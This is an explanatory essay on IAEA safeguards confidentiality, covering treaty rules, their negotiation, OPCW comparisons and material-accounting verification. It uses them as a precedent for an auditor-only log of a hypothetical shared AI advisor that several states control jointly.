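# IAEA safeguards confidentiality and the case for an auditor-only log of a shared AI advisor

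## What does the IAEA know that its member states may not see?

A shared AI advisor is a hypothetical, very capable question-answering AI system that several states would control jointly. Every member would want to use it but would worry about what the others ask it in private, such as how to get round a trade embargo or win a war against a fellow member. One answer is full publication, where every reply goes to all the member states or, in a stricter version, to the public as well. That would also reveal any sensitive information in the replies, including a member's trade secrets and the weak points of its power grid. The alternative is an auditor-only log, a complete record of questions and answers that only an independent inspecting body may read. The members would then have to trust the auditors when they said that everybody had kept to the rules.

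Governments already accept an arrangement of this sort for nuclear material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a Vienna-based intergovernmental organisation founded in 1957, holds detailed records of what nuclear material states have, where they keep it and how their plants work. Other states may not read most of these records, yet they rely on what the Agency concludes from them. This is a verified but non-public record, meaning that a body that has read it attests that the state kept a stated rule. The IAEA is a good precedent because its members include states that regard one another as enemies. The arrangement has also run long enough to have had public problems, including leaks of inspection data and accusations against inspectors.

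### The treaty and the agreements

*Treaty Verification*, a tutorial from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes safeguards as technical measures by which the Agency independently verifies that states do not misuse their nuclear facilities or material. Most safeguards work rests on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 5 March 1970. Under the treaty, China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States promise to pursue disarmament and not to pass nuclear weapons to anyone. In exchange, the other parties promise never to acquire such weapons and accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities, while keeping their access to peaceful nuclear technology.

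This scheme has two limits. Rockwood (2013) points out in *Legal Framework for IAEA Safeguards* that the NPT forbids explosive uses of nuclear material but not all military uses, because a number of states wanted to keep the option of nuclear-powered ships. Safeguards also require consent, which a state gives by concluding an agreement with the Agency, not merely by joining it.

Most states have a comprehensive safeguards agreement based on the model text INFCIRC/153 (an IAEA "information circular"). The agreement places all of a state's nuclear material under safeguards. The state submits an initial report of that material and a list of all its nuclear facilities, including those that are empty or still under construction, with design information on each. Inspectors then verify that the declaration is correct and complete.

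Many states add an Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement based on the 1997 model text INFCIRC/540, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. It covers the fuel cycle from uranium mines to nuclear waste, including related research, as well as every building on a nuclear site and the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. Inspectors may also collect environmental samples away from declared locations. A few states have other types of safeguards agreements. India and Pakistan have item-specific agreements, which cover only listed plants and materials, and the five nuclear-weapon states have voluntary agreements, under which the Agency applies safeguards at selected facilities.

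### Who runs the system

The Secretariat is the IAEA's staff, including its inspectors, and is led by Director General Rafael Grossi. It gathers the data and draws the conclusions. The Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, receives the Secretariat's safeguards reports and decides on non-compliance. Under the Agency's Statute, the Board can respond to a breach by calling on the state to put matters right, reporting the case to all IAEA members and to the United Nations Security Council and General Assembly, or demanding the return of material and equipment. The Agency reported Iran to the Security Council in 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The General Conference, in which every member has a seat, meets once a year. Its 70th session opened on 14 September 2026, according to Global Issues' *IAEA chief underscores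 commitment to nuclear safety and verification* (2026).

The Board and the General Conference are made up of governments. If a Board member learns something about a plant in Japan or Brazil, a foreign ministry learns it too, and an intelligence service or a competing reactor vendor may learn it next. The detailed records therefore stay within the Secretariat, the only one of the three bodies whose staff are supposed to work for no state.

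### What the Agency holds

Much of the IAEA's information comes from the inspected states. Plant design information shows how a facility works and where nuclear material moves inside it. Material accounts track that material. The Agency's 1965 safeguards document, which still governs the item-specific agreements, calls for a record of every receipt, transfer and use (reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 2026). The inventory has to give the material's nuclear and chemical composition, physical form and location on the date of the report. Operating reports describe what each plant has done since the last report and, as far as possible, what it will do next. Additional Protocol declarations add information on research, manufacturing and exports. A thief, a competitor or an air force planner could use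 nearly all of this information.

The Agency also produces its own data from inspections, camera footage, seal checks and sample analysis. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) gives the totals for 2025 from a video the Agency showed at its safeguards symposium in November 2026. The Agency collected nearly 1,000 samples, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals. It also acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, compared with 1,768 in the IAEA's own fact sheet for 2023. Acquiring these images requires neither a visa nor the state's consent, so they are useful where inspectors cannot go.

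Other governments also give the IAEA information, including what their intelligence services believe about a rival. This is the most awkward information the agency holds, because the accused state wants to protect its activities and the supplying state wants to protect its sources.

Lastly, the Secretariat draws its own conclusions from all this information. IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), a report to the General Conference, describes how a group of staff for each state evaluates the information. To help plan inspections, the group identifies the routes by which the state could obtain material for a weapon and estimates how long each would take. A route of two years or less counts as near term, two to five years as medium term, and anything longer as long term. Short routes, and routes through sensitive steps such as enrichment,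 get more inspection effort. The method is public, but the Agency's estimate of how quickly a particular country could obtain the material is not. Neither that country nor its neighbours would want the estimate circulated.

### Who may see it

Under the 1965 document, the Agency may not "publish or communicate to any State, organization or person" what it learns through safeguards, apart from a few exceptions. It may give specific information to the Board, but only as far as its safeguards duties require, and to staff who need it for their work. The Board may release summary lists of the items under safeguards, but releasing anything more requires the agreement of all the states directly concerned. The later agreements have their own confidentiality clauses. The information the Agency must protect in this way is generally called safeguards confidential information.

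In the table, "extracts" means whatever the Secretariat has to put into a report in order to explain a finding or a problem.

| Kind of record | Inspected state | Inspectors | Board | All members | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant design information | Supplies it | Yes | Extracts | Extracts | No |
| Material accounts | Supplies them | Yes | Extracts | Extracts | Summaries only |
| Inspection results | Learns its own | Yes | Conclusions and extracts | Conclusions and extracts | Conclusions only |
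| Camera and seal data | Depends on the plant | Yes | Extracts | Extracts | Worldwide counts |
| Environmental samples | Results that raise questions | Yes | Extracts | Extracts | Worldwide counts |
| Additional Protocol declarations | Supplies them | Yes | Extracts | Extracts | No |
| Information from third states | What the Agency's questions reveal | Only staff who need it | Extracts, if used | Extracts, if used | No |

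The table simplifies a good deal. "Yes" in the inspectors' column means that only staff with a reason to see the file can see it. The entries for camera data and for information from third states are the least certain, because practice differs from case to case. The 1965 wording applies to any information that the Agency obtains in connection with safeguards, which is wide enough to cover a tip from a foreign government.

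The columns for the Board and for all members are the same, although the 1965 rule mentions only the Board. In practice, Board papers are marked "restricted distribution", which means that they go to member states but not to the public. Dawn's *IAEA report calls on Iran to fully cooperate, let inspections resume* (2026), drawing on Reuters, describes a confidential report on Iran that the Agency had sent to member states. A seat on the Board therefore gives a state a vote on how to respond to a report more than it gives better access to the evidence. The large difference in access is between the Secretariat and all governments, including those on the Board.

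The extracts get longer the more trouble a state is in, and are far shorter for a state in good standing. The IAEA's June 2026 report on Iran, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), went to the Board and the Security Council in parallel and goes through the dispute letter by letter. It quotes Iran's reply of 2 February, which called normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable", and records the Agency's request, four days later, to examine the design of a plant where it had cancelled a visit in June 2025.

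Safeguards confidentiality protects the inspected state, which can waive it to publicise a favourable result. In June 2026 Japan's representative told the Board that his country had received the Agency's most favourable conclusion every year since 2004 (Shimizu, 2026, *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*). The United Arab Emirates' nuclear regulator publicised the country's fourth such conclusion in a row, according to Gulf News' *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?*.

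### What the conclusions cover

Each year the Secretariat sends the Board a Safeguards Implementation Report on its results and problems, and the Agency publishes a summary called the Safeguards Statement. The latest one covers 2025. Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Arabic-language news report, gives its figures: the Agency applied safeguards for 190 states and carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, at more than 1,400 nuclear facilities and other locations. It drew conclusions for 179 of the states. (The video that Xinhua reports has 191 states. The extra one is probably North Korea, which has an agreement on paper and no inspectors.)

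The conclusions differ in strength. Of the 190 states, 182 had comprehensive safeguards agreements, and 138 of those also had Additional Protocols in force. For 75 of the 138, the Agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, the favourable result that Japan and the Emirates publicised. For the other 63, it concluded only that *declared* material remained in peaceful activities, because it was still evaluating whether they had anything undeclared. It reached the same narrower conclusion for 32 states with a comprehensive agreement but no Additional Protocol.

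For 2025, the IAEA drew no safeguards conclusion for eleven states. These states are not suspects. They have little or no nuclear material and still use an old version of the small quantities protocol, which suspends most of a comprehensive safeguards agreement, including the initial report of nuclear material and the Agency's right to verify it. The Agency has decided that it cannot reach a credible conclusion without these. By its count, there were 15 such states and 175 conclusions for 2024. Four states amended their protocols during 2025, and both totals changed by four. This is encouraging for an auditor-only log because the Agency refused to vouch for states whose records it had no right to check, even where the risk was tiny.

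### Three kinds of secrecy

Nuclear information can be kept secret from the public, from other states or from inspectors. Each kind of secrecy protects something different, and the arguments for them are not equally strong, but discussions of nuclear confidentiality often fail to distinguish them.

Secrecy from the public is the weakest kind. It covers papers that many governments already hold and that journalists regularly obtain. Reuters saw the June report on Iran, and Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Iran gegen Wiederaufnahme von Inspektionen* summarises an Iran report that it calls non-public, using a copy that the German news agency dpa had obtained. Leaks of raw inspection data are more serious.

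The IAEA Secretariat holds ledgers, plant designs and declarations that it does not show to other states. A government that opens its enrichment plant to inspectors does so on the understanding that its rivals will not receive the drawings. With an auditor-only log, a government would have the same assurance that its rivals will not see the questions it puts to the advisor.

The IAEA does not see everything, although people tend to assume that it does and keeps what it sees confidential. The 1965 document limits the Agency to requiring the minimum design information it needs for its review. Under managed access, inspectors answer their question at a site without seeing specified sensitive details. Safeguards do not cover the weapons programmes of the five nuclear-weapon states. A state can also refuse inspections. Iran has allowed hardly any since the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear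 sites, and the Agency is still asking what became of Iran's enriched uranium.

The IAEA's experience is directly relevant to keeping records from other states and the public. But an auditor-only log is by definition complete, so its auditors would read every question a government asked, including those about its own defences. The model safeguards agreements have never required a state to disclose that much to an inspector.

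## Which rules keep safeguards data confidential, and how were they agreed?

The IAEA's Statute binds its officials personally to confidentiality, and each safeguards agreement binds the Agency itself towards the state that signed it. Staff regulations and internal procedures supply the detail, much of which governments negotiated in 1996 and 1997, when they were about to give inspectors far more information than before.

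### The duties on the Agency and its staff

Article VII.F of the Statute, in force since 1957, forbids the Director General and the staff to disclose "any industrial secret or other confidential information" they learn through their official duties. The article does not define "confidential" or set a penalty.

Paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153, the model for comprehensive safeguards agreements, is more exact. It obliges the Agency to use "every precaution" in guarding trade secrets and anything else confidential that it learns through safeguards. It also keeps the ban on disclosure from the Agency's 1965 safeguards document, with limited exceptions for the Board and for staff who need the information. The Board may receive only what the Agency's responsibilities require, so the Secretariat has to judge how much that is whenever it writes a report. The IAEA's *Communication dated 4 February 2021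 from the Permanent Mission* (2021) contains Iran's version of the paragraph. It is a letter from Iran's ambassador that the Agency circulated at Iran's request. Iran uses the letter to argue its side of a long dispute, but the treaty clauses quoted in it are standard.

The Agency may publish summarised information on a state's nuclear material only if the Board decides to and the states directly concerned agree. The 1965 text, as the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reprints it, let the Board release summary lists without anyone else's consent. Iran and the Agency disagree about the scope of the consent rule.

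Paragraph 8 limits what the Agency collects, and therefore what can leak from it. The 1965 document allowed the Agency to require only the minimum design information it needed, and paragraph 8 extends that limit to everything the Agency asks for under the agreement. If a design is especially sensitive, the state can keep the papers in the country and have inspectors examine them there.

Article 15 of the Additional Protocol requires the Agency to "maintain a stringent regime" against the disclosure of commercial, technological and industrial secrets and other confidential information. The regime must include principles for handling the information, conditions of staff employment, and procedures for breaches and alleged breaches. The Board must approve the regime and review it periodically.

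Staff Regulation 1.06 is the broadest of these rules because it covers all information, secret or not, that employees know through their position and the Agency has not made public. Employees may not share this information with any person or government, use it for private advantage, or publish anything based on it without the Director General's written approval. These duties "shall not cease upon separation from the Secretariat", so they bind retired inspectors for life. According to Iran's letter, departing staff must also affirm that they have kept no confidential safeguards documents.

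The Director General can authorise a disclosure under the regulation, but his permission protects only the employee. The Agency could still breach paragraph 5 if the information went to another state.

### How states negotiated Article 15

The Additional Protocol came out of a review of safeguards that began in 1991, after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme. The Board's Committee 24 negotiated the text in 1996 and 1997. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck reconstruct the talks from the committee's records in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (2010), written for the US government's Brookhaven National Laboratory.

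The Secretariat's first two drafts relied on paragraph 5 and had no article on confidentiality. Mexico asked for one at a Board meeting in March 1996, and the third draft contained a single sentence promising a stringent regime.

States made the request because they were worried about what they would have to hand over next, not because of a leak. Some of the protocol's new declarations would be about private companies that had never dealt with a nuclear regulator. Spain told the committee that the Agency had never had a problem with confidentiality, and Rosenthal and colleagues, writing in 2010, knew of no violation of paragraph 5. Iran, which had complained to the Agency in writing in 2005, would have disagreed.

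In July 1996, Japan told the committee that the amount of confidential information would grow significantly and that the draft offered no mechanism to protect it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, had a whole annex on the subject. Other delegations then submitted their own proposals, most of which were not adopted.

| State | Proposal | Outcome in Article 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Required contents for the regime, Board approval and a yearly report to the Board | Required contents, Board approval and periodic review |
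| Korea | An independent commission of a few states to monitor the regime and check that inspectors followed the rules | No commission |
| Germany | Each member state to treat a leak by Agency staff as a violation of its own secrecy laws | No duty to prosecute |
| Spain | A statement of the Agency's responsibility if it failed to protect information | No statement |
| Brazil | The Agency and the state to use "all available means" against whoever disclosed the information | No such duty |

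Japan came closest to getting what it wanted. Germany did not get its way on national law, but it did on a smaller point. The chairman's fourth draft had put the procedures for breaches of confidentiality under the heading of staff employment. Germany objected that this would limit them to staff discipline, and the final text lists them separately.

Korea's commission would have been awkward, because a few governments would have had to look closely at work on other governments' plants to check how inspectors handled confidential files. Brazil pointed out that it would be hard to prosecute an inspector who broke confidentiality after leaving the Agency. Rosenthal and colleagues read this as an attempt to limit what states would have to declare. It may have been, but the difficulty was real and the committee did not solve it.

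States also disagreed about which information the new regime would protect. The United Kingdom wanted to delete some words that it thought added nothing. Germany, Iran, the United States, Turkey and Nigeria insisted on keeping them so that the same rules would cover information from both the older agreements and the new protocol, and their view prevailed.

The Secretariat accepted that the article needed more detail. It told the committee that the protocol should state a clear legal duty but leave out the practical measures for meeting it, because those would need constant improvement. It was already looking at better physical protection for its files and at staff penalty clauses like those under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

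This is a good argument for leaving rules about locks, filing and computers out of the treaty. Office security rules written in 1997 would be obsolete today, and to change them the Agency would have to reopen its protocol with every state that has one. The argument is weaker for leaving out penalties and dispute settlement, which do not go out of date in the same way and will matter most to a state whose secret has just leaked.

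### What the Board endorsed in 1997

The Secretariat described its confidentiality regime in a paper to the Board, GOV/2897, dated 13 February 1997. The Board generally endorsed the regime in March, and on 15 May it approved the protocol, which opened more of states' industry to inspectors. According to Iran's letter, the committee had drafted the protocol assuming that the Board would adopt the confidentiality regime first or at the same time. The members of a shared AI advisor would probably also want the rules on auditors settled before anybody typed a question.

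The Board also asked for more detail. A group of experts, open to all member states and chaired by Steven McIntosh of Australia, reviewed a draft on 6 November 1997. The Secretariat revised the draft and submitted it eight days later as GOV/2959, which supplements the first paper.

The regime starts from the principle that spreading information about peaceful nuclear energy is one of the Agency's basic activities. Safeguards are an exception because states have a legitimate interest in protecting some information for safety or proprietary reasons. A state may ask the Agency to classify a document as safeguards confidential, and the Agency may not declassify it without the state's consent. According to the papers, the duty of silence applies to both current and former staff.

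The right to have a document classified is strong and has no time limit, but paragraph 5 makes an exception so that the Board may still receive whatever the Agency's responsibilities require. Iran says it has frequently asked the Secretariat to treat all information gathered during verification there as confidential. Without the exception, a state under suspicion could use such a request to stop the Agency from explaining to the Board what was wrong.

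The Secretariat has updated the regime since then. Rosenthal and colleagues list a November 1998 paper that included notices to staff about their obligations, a May 1999 paper, and a February 2002 progress report. In September 2020 the General Conference urged the Director General to exercise "the highest vigilance" in protecting classified safeguards information. It also asked him to keep the procedures under review and report to the Board periodically. None of the treaty clauses sets a standard for computer security, so that protection depends on what the Secretariat does from year to year.

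### The chemical weapons inspectorate

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verifies compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which includes much of what the nuclear negotiators left out. Under the convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, the OPCW's Director-General must investigate whenever a member state alleges a breach, must punish staff who have broken their obligations, and may waive their immunity in serious cases. The annex also created a standing commission for disputes.

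The detailed procedures are in a separate Policy on Confidentiality, which the member states can revise without amending the treaty. They amended the policy in 2005, according to the document list for the OPCW's *Confidentiality Commission*, and the current revision dates from 2017. Both the OPCW and the IAEA can therefore update their procedures, but they differ over which matters belong in the treaty.

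They differ more sharply over what member states see. The OPCW routinely gives every member the other members' initial and annual declarations. Under the version of the policy posted by the OPCW (2019), each member has an "unquestionable need to know" what it requires to be sure that the others are complying. This arrangement falls between an auditor-only log and full publication to all members. Because it leaves many governments holding one another's confidential data, the Convention binds them as well as the staff. A government must protect what it receives at the level the OPCW has set and, on request, name the individuals who have had it.

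The OPCW's secretariat grades confidential papers as restricted, protected or highly protected. It is supposed to record who has seen each item, with the date and time. It must tell a state at least thirty days before it clears an employee to see confidential information about that state. It files plant data under codes where it can, so that a stray page does not identify the plant. Inspectors must not record things they happen to notice that are unrelated to compliance. Nearly all of these rules would suit a log of AI conversations, but the last would not, because a complete log records everything.

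The policy also sets out a procedure for breaches. The Director-General must investigate if a member state makes a written allegation, or if there is enough factual evidence to support a reasonable belief that somebody has broken the rules. He first decides whether there is a case to answer. If there is, he may suspend the employee, stop their pay or cut off their access during the inquiry. An inquiry that lasts longer than three months requires a progress report. Those directly involved receive the full final report, and any member state may request a version without the confidential details.

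Any unauthorised disclosure counts as a breach, "regardless of the intention or the consequences", so an inspector who leaks a document because he believes the organisation has reached a false conclusion has still broken the rules. Motive matters only when the Director-General weighs how serious the breach was.

The OPCW used this kind of investigation to look into disclosures about its inquiry into the alleged 2018 chemical attack in Douma, Syria. Diplomat Magazine's *OPCW's Director-General Shares Report Findings with States Parties* reports that the investigators found two people, named only as Inspectors A and B, had committed serious breaches that were "deliberate and premeditated". The investigators recommended more confidentiality training, and the organisation was reviewing its internal rules.

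The Confidentiality Commission deals with disputes rather than individual leakers. A member state dissatisfied with the Director-General's report on a breach can ask for the Commission to meet. The member states can also refer a case to it, and two states can choose it to settle a dispute between them. It has 20 members, four from each of five regions, who serve in a personal capacity. It tries mediation first. If that fails, it writes a report with non-binding recommendations. It can give a binding ruling only if two states in dispute have agreed to one beforehand.

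The Commission's founders tried to make it independent. An early OPCW report records the Commission's view that OPCW staff should not run the Commission's registry, because this could look like a conflict of interest in disputes involving the OPCW. The Permanent Court of Arbitration has run the registry under a 1998 agreement. The Commission's members are less clearly independent of their governments. The OPCW announced in 2017 that the Commission had elected Iran's permanent representative to the OPCW as its chair. But the OPCW's membership list for 2023 to 2025 includes a Russian, a Ukrainian and an Iranian, so countries in bitter dispute are at least willing to share the work.

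The Commission has probably never heard a case. Its members practised handling a dispute at their 2016 meeting (OPCW, 2016) and worked through a mock case in 2017. The OPCW's *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2024) describes them as well equipped to act "if called upon". The Commission has to report each year on the disputes it has handled, so a real one should have left some trace. Its record is therefore little evidence of how well such a body would work under pressure. The Commission may still do some good by existing, since a state that distrusts the Director-General's investigation can take the dispute there. In 2021, Iran asked the IAEA to consider creating its own commission.

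### Who can punish a leaker?

An IAEA employee who leaks confidential safeguards data is accountable first to the Director General, who heads the staff. Article 15 requires procedures for handling breaches, but it leaves the Secretariat and the Board to decide what action to take and who should take it.

An employer has few ways to punish someone who has already left. The OPCW's policy allows its Director-General to censure former employees in writing, bar them from working there again, or take away financial entitlements such as those from the provident fund. Losing a pension payment might deter someone tempted to talk to a journalist, but it would matter much less to someone taking money from a foreign intelligence service.

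Criminal punishment is possible in principle, but immunity complicates it. Rockwood explains that IAEA inspectors are immune from legal process for anything they say, write or do in their official capacity. During a mission, no state may seize their baggage, interfere with their papers, or arrest or detain them, even for private acts. The immunity also applies in countries they pass through on the way. Its legal basis is Article XV.B of the Statute and a separate agreement on privileges and immunities, and every safeguards agreement incorporates the relevant parts.

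Without this immunity, a government that disliked an inspector's findings could lock him up or read his notes. But a government that suspects an inspector of spying also cannot arrest him immediately, and has to complain to his employer instead. Immunity of this sort generally exists for the organisation's benefit rather than the individual's, and the organisation can waive it. The OPCW's policy allows a waiver only for serious breaches where the investigation has identified who was responsible and someone has suffered damage as a result. The employee may be able to appeal.

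Immunity is less of an obstacle after an inspector retires. It still covers his official acts while in service, but selling a plant's layout from memory years later would hardly count as one. The prosecutor must still find a crime to charge, and a law that protects a country's own secrets may not cover foreign secrets that one of its citizens learned at the IAEA. Germany's 1996 proposal would have closed this gap by making every member state treat such a leak as a violation of its own law. The OPCW's policy closes it only partly. Member states are expected to bring proceedings when the Director-General waives immunity, but the policy does not prescribe what their laws should contain.

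Even Germany's proposal would have been weak against an inspector who passed secrets to his own government, because the country best placed to prosecute him would be the one that had benefited. The same problem would arise if an auditor of a shared AI advisor told his own government what a rival had asked it. The members would have to rely on catching him and removing him from the job.

Governments that leak are even harder to punish. The IAEA rules described above bind the Agency and its staff, but the Board and other member states routinely receive confidential reports. A diplomat who gives one to a reporter breaks none of those rules, although he may break his own country's. At the OPCW, by contrast, the Director-General can ask a member state to account for how it handled confidential information and can take the matter to the Executive Council.

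An injured state might also want redress from the organisation itself, which Spain asked about in 1996. The OPCW's annex rules this out by exempting the organisation from liability for its staff's breaches of confidentiality. Article 15 gives the IAEA no such exemption. The IAEA Secretariat told Committee 24 that paragraph 17 of INFCIRC/153 already applied, so a breach of the Agency's international obligations would be settled under international law. The nuclear rules are therefore more favourable to the injured state on this point, though they are otherwise less extensive.

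## How do inspectors verify compliance without taking every secret away?

Since leakers are so hard to punish, states have also tried to limit what inspectors learn. They can do this because the Agency's main task is to check whether any declared nuclear material has gone missing. It can do that mostly with weights and chemical analyses, which reveal little about how a plant works.

### Counting the plutonium

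Comprehensive safeguards agreements make material accounting the basic method, with seals and cameras in support. The operator divides a plant into material balance areas, zones whose boundaries let it measure everything that enters or leaves. It keeps a running record of these transfers, which shows how much material each zone should contain. From time to time it measures what is actually there. The model agreement, as the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reprints it, defines the difference between the two figures as material unaccounted for:

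material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Take an invented plutonium store that starts the year with 500 kg. It receives 300 kg and ships out 280 kg, so it should have 520 kg left. The operator measures 517 kg:

500 + 300 − 280 − 517 = 3 kg

These 3 kg could be unaccounted for without any theft, because scales and laboratory analyses are slightly inaccurate and some plutonium sticks to equipment or leaves with the waste. Suppose the combined errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 kg. If nothing were missing, the result would fall within 1.5 kg of zero about two-thirds of the time, and it would reach 3 kg or more by chance in about one balance in 44. An inspectorate that checked 1,000 such balances a year would see this about 23 times and could hardly accuse somebody each time.

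Suppose inspectors raise an alarm only when the measured loss reaches 4.5 kg, or three standard deviations. If nothing is missing, they will have a false alarm about 0.1% of the time. If somebody has taken 8 kg, the measurements will cluster around 8 kg instead of zero. The alarm will fail only when errors hide more than 3.5 kg of the loss, so inspectors will detect the theft about 99% of the time.

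Eight kilograms is the Agency's "significant quantity" of plutonium, the approximate amount at which it can no longer rule out that a state could make a bomb. The figure allows for plutonium lost during manufacturing. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg, and critics have long argued that the Agency's figure is too high. If 4 kg were enough, the alarm in the example would detect a loss of that size only about 37% of the time.

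Accounting also gets weaker as plants get bigger, because the errors tend to grow with the amount of material. The table compares the store with a plant whose error has a standard deviation ten times as large, 15 kg. The inspectors again set the alarm at three standard deviations, which is 45 kg for this plant.

| Plutonium actually missing | Chance of an alarm at the store | Chance of an alarm at the larger plant |
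|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 3 kg | 16% | 0.3% |
| 4.5 kg | 50% | 0.3% |
| 8 kg | 99% | 0.7% |
| 60 kg | Practically certain | 84% |

At the larger plant, inspectors would almost never detect the loss of enough plutonium for one bomb through accounting alone, so they have to rely much more on cameras, seals and smaller accounting zones.

A thief could evade the alarm even at the small store by stealing slowly. If he took 2 kg in each of four accounting periods, he would have only about an 18% chance of setting it off at least once, assuming errors were independent between periods. Inspectors would do somewhat better by adding the four results. The expected total would be 8 kg with a standard deviation of 3 kg, so an alarm set at 9 kg would go off about 37% of the time.

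Yearly accounts can also be too slow. The model agreement's objective is "timely detection", and the time available depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into bomb parts. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* gives a definition of this conversion time that excludes transporting the stolen material and assembling the weapon. The Agency sets a target detection time for each category of material and uses it to decide how often to inspect. For separated plutonium the target is about a month, so inspectors must make extra visits between full inventories.

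Nuclear material accounting lets inspectors check whether a state's records are complete without learning why it wants the plutonium. A log of AI conversations offers no equivalent check, because there is no physical stock that would reveal a deleted conversation. Auditors would need a separate count of the advisor's answers to compare with the log.

### Testing the state's own books

The operator counts the material, so a dishonest one could write down 520 kg and report that nothing was missing. The model agreement therefore requires the Agency to verify the state's findings, partly by taking its own measurements.

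Inspectors start by comparing the plant's records with the reports the state has sent to the IAEA, and the shipper's figure for each transfer with the receiver's. They may also see how the operator calibrated its instruments and estimated its measurement errors, because an operator who exaggerates those errors can hide a larger loss of nuclear material.

Inspectors then check the material itself. The model agreement lets them observe sampling at the plant, obtain duplicate samples for their own analysis, and have the plant's laboratory analyse standard samples from the Agency. They can also use their own measuring equipment. In most plants they cannot measure everything, so they choose containers at random.

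Suppose a store keeps its plutonium in 100 containers of about 5 kg each, and inspectors check 20 of them at random. If a thief emptied two containers, there is a 64% chance that the inspectors would check neither. If he took 0.8 kg from each of ten containers instead, they would check at least one of the ten about 90% of the time, but they would need an instrument accurate enough to detect the missing 0.8 kg. If he took 80 grams from every container, every one they checked would be short, but they would need a very precise measurement to detect it. Inspectors therefore make quick, rough checks on many containers and slow, accurate ones on a few.

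If the seal on a container is intact and is the one the Agency attached, nobody should have opened the container since, so inspectors don't have to measure it again on every visit. They use cameras for things they cannot easily seal, such as a spent fuel pond where the operator has to move things around. Seals and cameras both keep working when inspectors are away. This was useful during the pandemic, when travel restrictions made safeguards work much more difficult, according to Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese website on disarmament. Cameras can reveal more about a plant's technology than seals, which reveal almost nothing, so the two sides agree in advance on any equipment the Agency installs.

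Environmental samples test whether a plant has done something that is not in its records. Inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth, and laboratories analyse the particles it picks up. If a plant has declared that it enriches uranium only to 5%, particles of much higher enrichment need an explanation. Sometimes the explanation is innocent, such as contaminated equipment from abroad. Sampling helps protect a plant's secrets because inspectors can leave with dust instead of photographs, although the dust may reveal more about the plant's past than its owner expected.

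Under the Additional Protocol, if the IAEA wants to visit a place the state has not declared, its inspectors may at first only collect environmental samples there. If the samples do not settle the question, the inspectors may look around and use radiation detectors, but anything further requires the state's agreement.

These checks work best at declared plants. In Iraq, careful accounting at such plants did not uncover the secret programme before 1991, and the later rules on access are mostly an attempt to address that failure.

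### How far inspectors may go

The agreements that states sign restrict inspectors much more than the Agency's founding Statute does. Rockwood explains that Article XII of the Statute gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data", and to anyone whose job involves the safeguarded material, as far as they need it for their task.

During routine inspections under a comprehensive agreement, inspectors may look at the relevant records but may visit only the strategic points that the state and the Agency have listed beforehand. Together, these points should provide the information "necessary and sufficient" for safeguards. An inspector who wants to see more has to use another procedure, such as a special inspection, which requires consulting the state first.

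The model agreement also limits how long inspectors may spend at a plant. For plutonium plants above a certain size, the yearly maximum for routine inspections is 30 × √E person-days, where E is the stock or yearly throughput in kilograms, whichever is larger. The invented store, with about 500 kg, could receive up to 671 person-days of inspection a year. The maximum for a store with four times as much plutonium would be only twice as high. The limit for a reactor is 50 person-days a year. The Agency and the state may change these limits if the Board finds the change reasonable.

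Inspectors may not operate any equipment or give orders to the plant's staff. If they want a valve opened, they have to ask. The state may send an escort with them, as long as the escort does not delay them. These rules were written partly for reasons of cost and safety, but they also make it hard for an inspector to wander through a plant collecting information for a competitor.

The rules for some military work are a large concession to secrecy. The NPT does not forbid nuclear-powered ships, so paragraph 14 of the model agreement lets a state withdraw material from safeguards to use as submarine fuel. The state tells the Agency the total quantity and composition of the material, but the arrangement must not involve "classified knowledge of the military activity". Safeguards apply again when the material returns to peaceful use, but until then the Agency cannot check what the navy is doing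 with it.

### Keeping designs and processes out of the files

A state may keep especially sensitive designs on its own premises for inspectors to study, provided the papers stay readily available there for the Agency to examine again. Keeping them there protects the state against theft or hacking at the Agency's headquarters in Vienna, but it offers less protection against an inspector who remembers the designs and discloses them.

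A state can also ask for a special material balance area around a process step that involves commercial secrets. If a fuel manufacturer has a secret way of treating uranium powder, for example, inspectors can measure the powder going in and the product and waste coming out without watching the treatment. The accounts should still balance, but if material is missing, inspectors know only that it disappeared somewhere inside the area. Measurement errors are also larger in an area that holds a lot of material at once, so a state could weaken the accounts by drawing the area too wide. The Agency therefore considers how accurately it can close the balance when it decides on the size of an area.

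If unusual circumstances require further restrictions, the state and the Agency must promptly work out how the Agency can still do its job. The Director General must report each arrangement to the Board, so other governments learn that a state has asked for special treatment. This should discourage frivolous requests.

### Managed access and how states negotiated it

The closed box is little help in many of the places that the Additional Protocol opened to inspectors, because there may be no nuclear material going in or out to measure. Article 7 of the protocol instead provides for managed access, in which the state might cover equipment, turn off a screen or take the inspectors down a different corridor.

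The Secretariat left managed access out of its first draft because the existing agreements already gave sensitive processes some protection. In December 1995, South Africa asked the Board for a managed access clause, and the Secretariat added one to its second draft. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, hardly anybody in Committee 24 objected to it. Delegations argued mainly about the grounds on which a state could use it.

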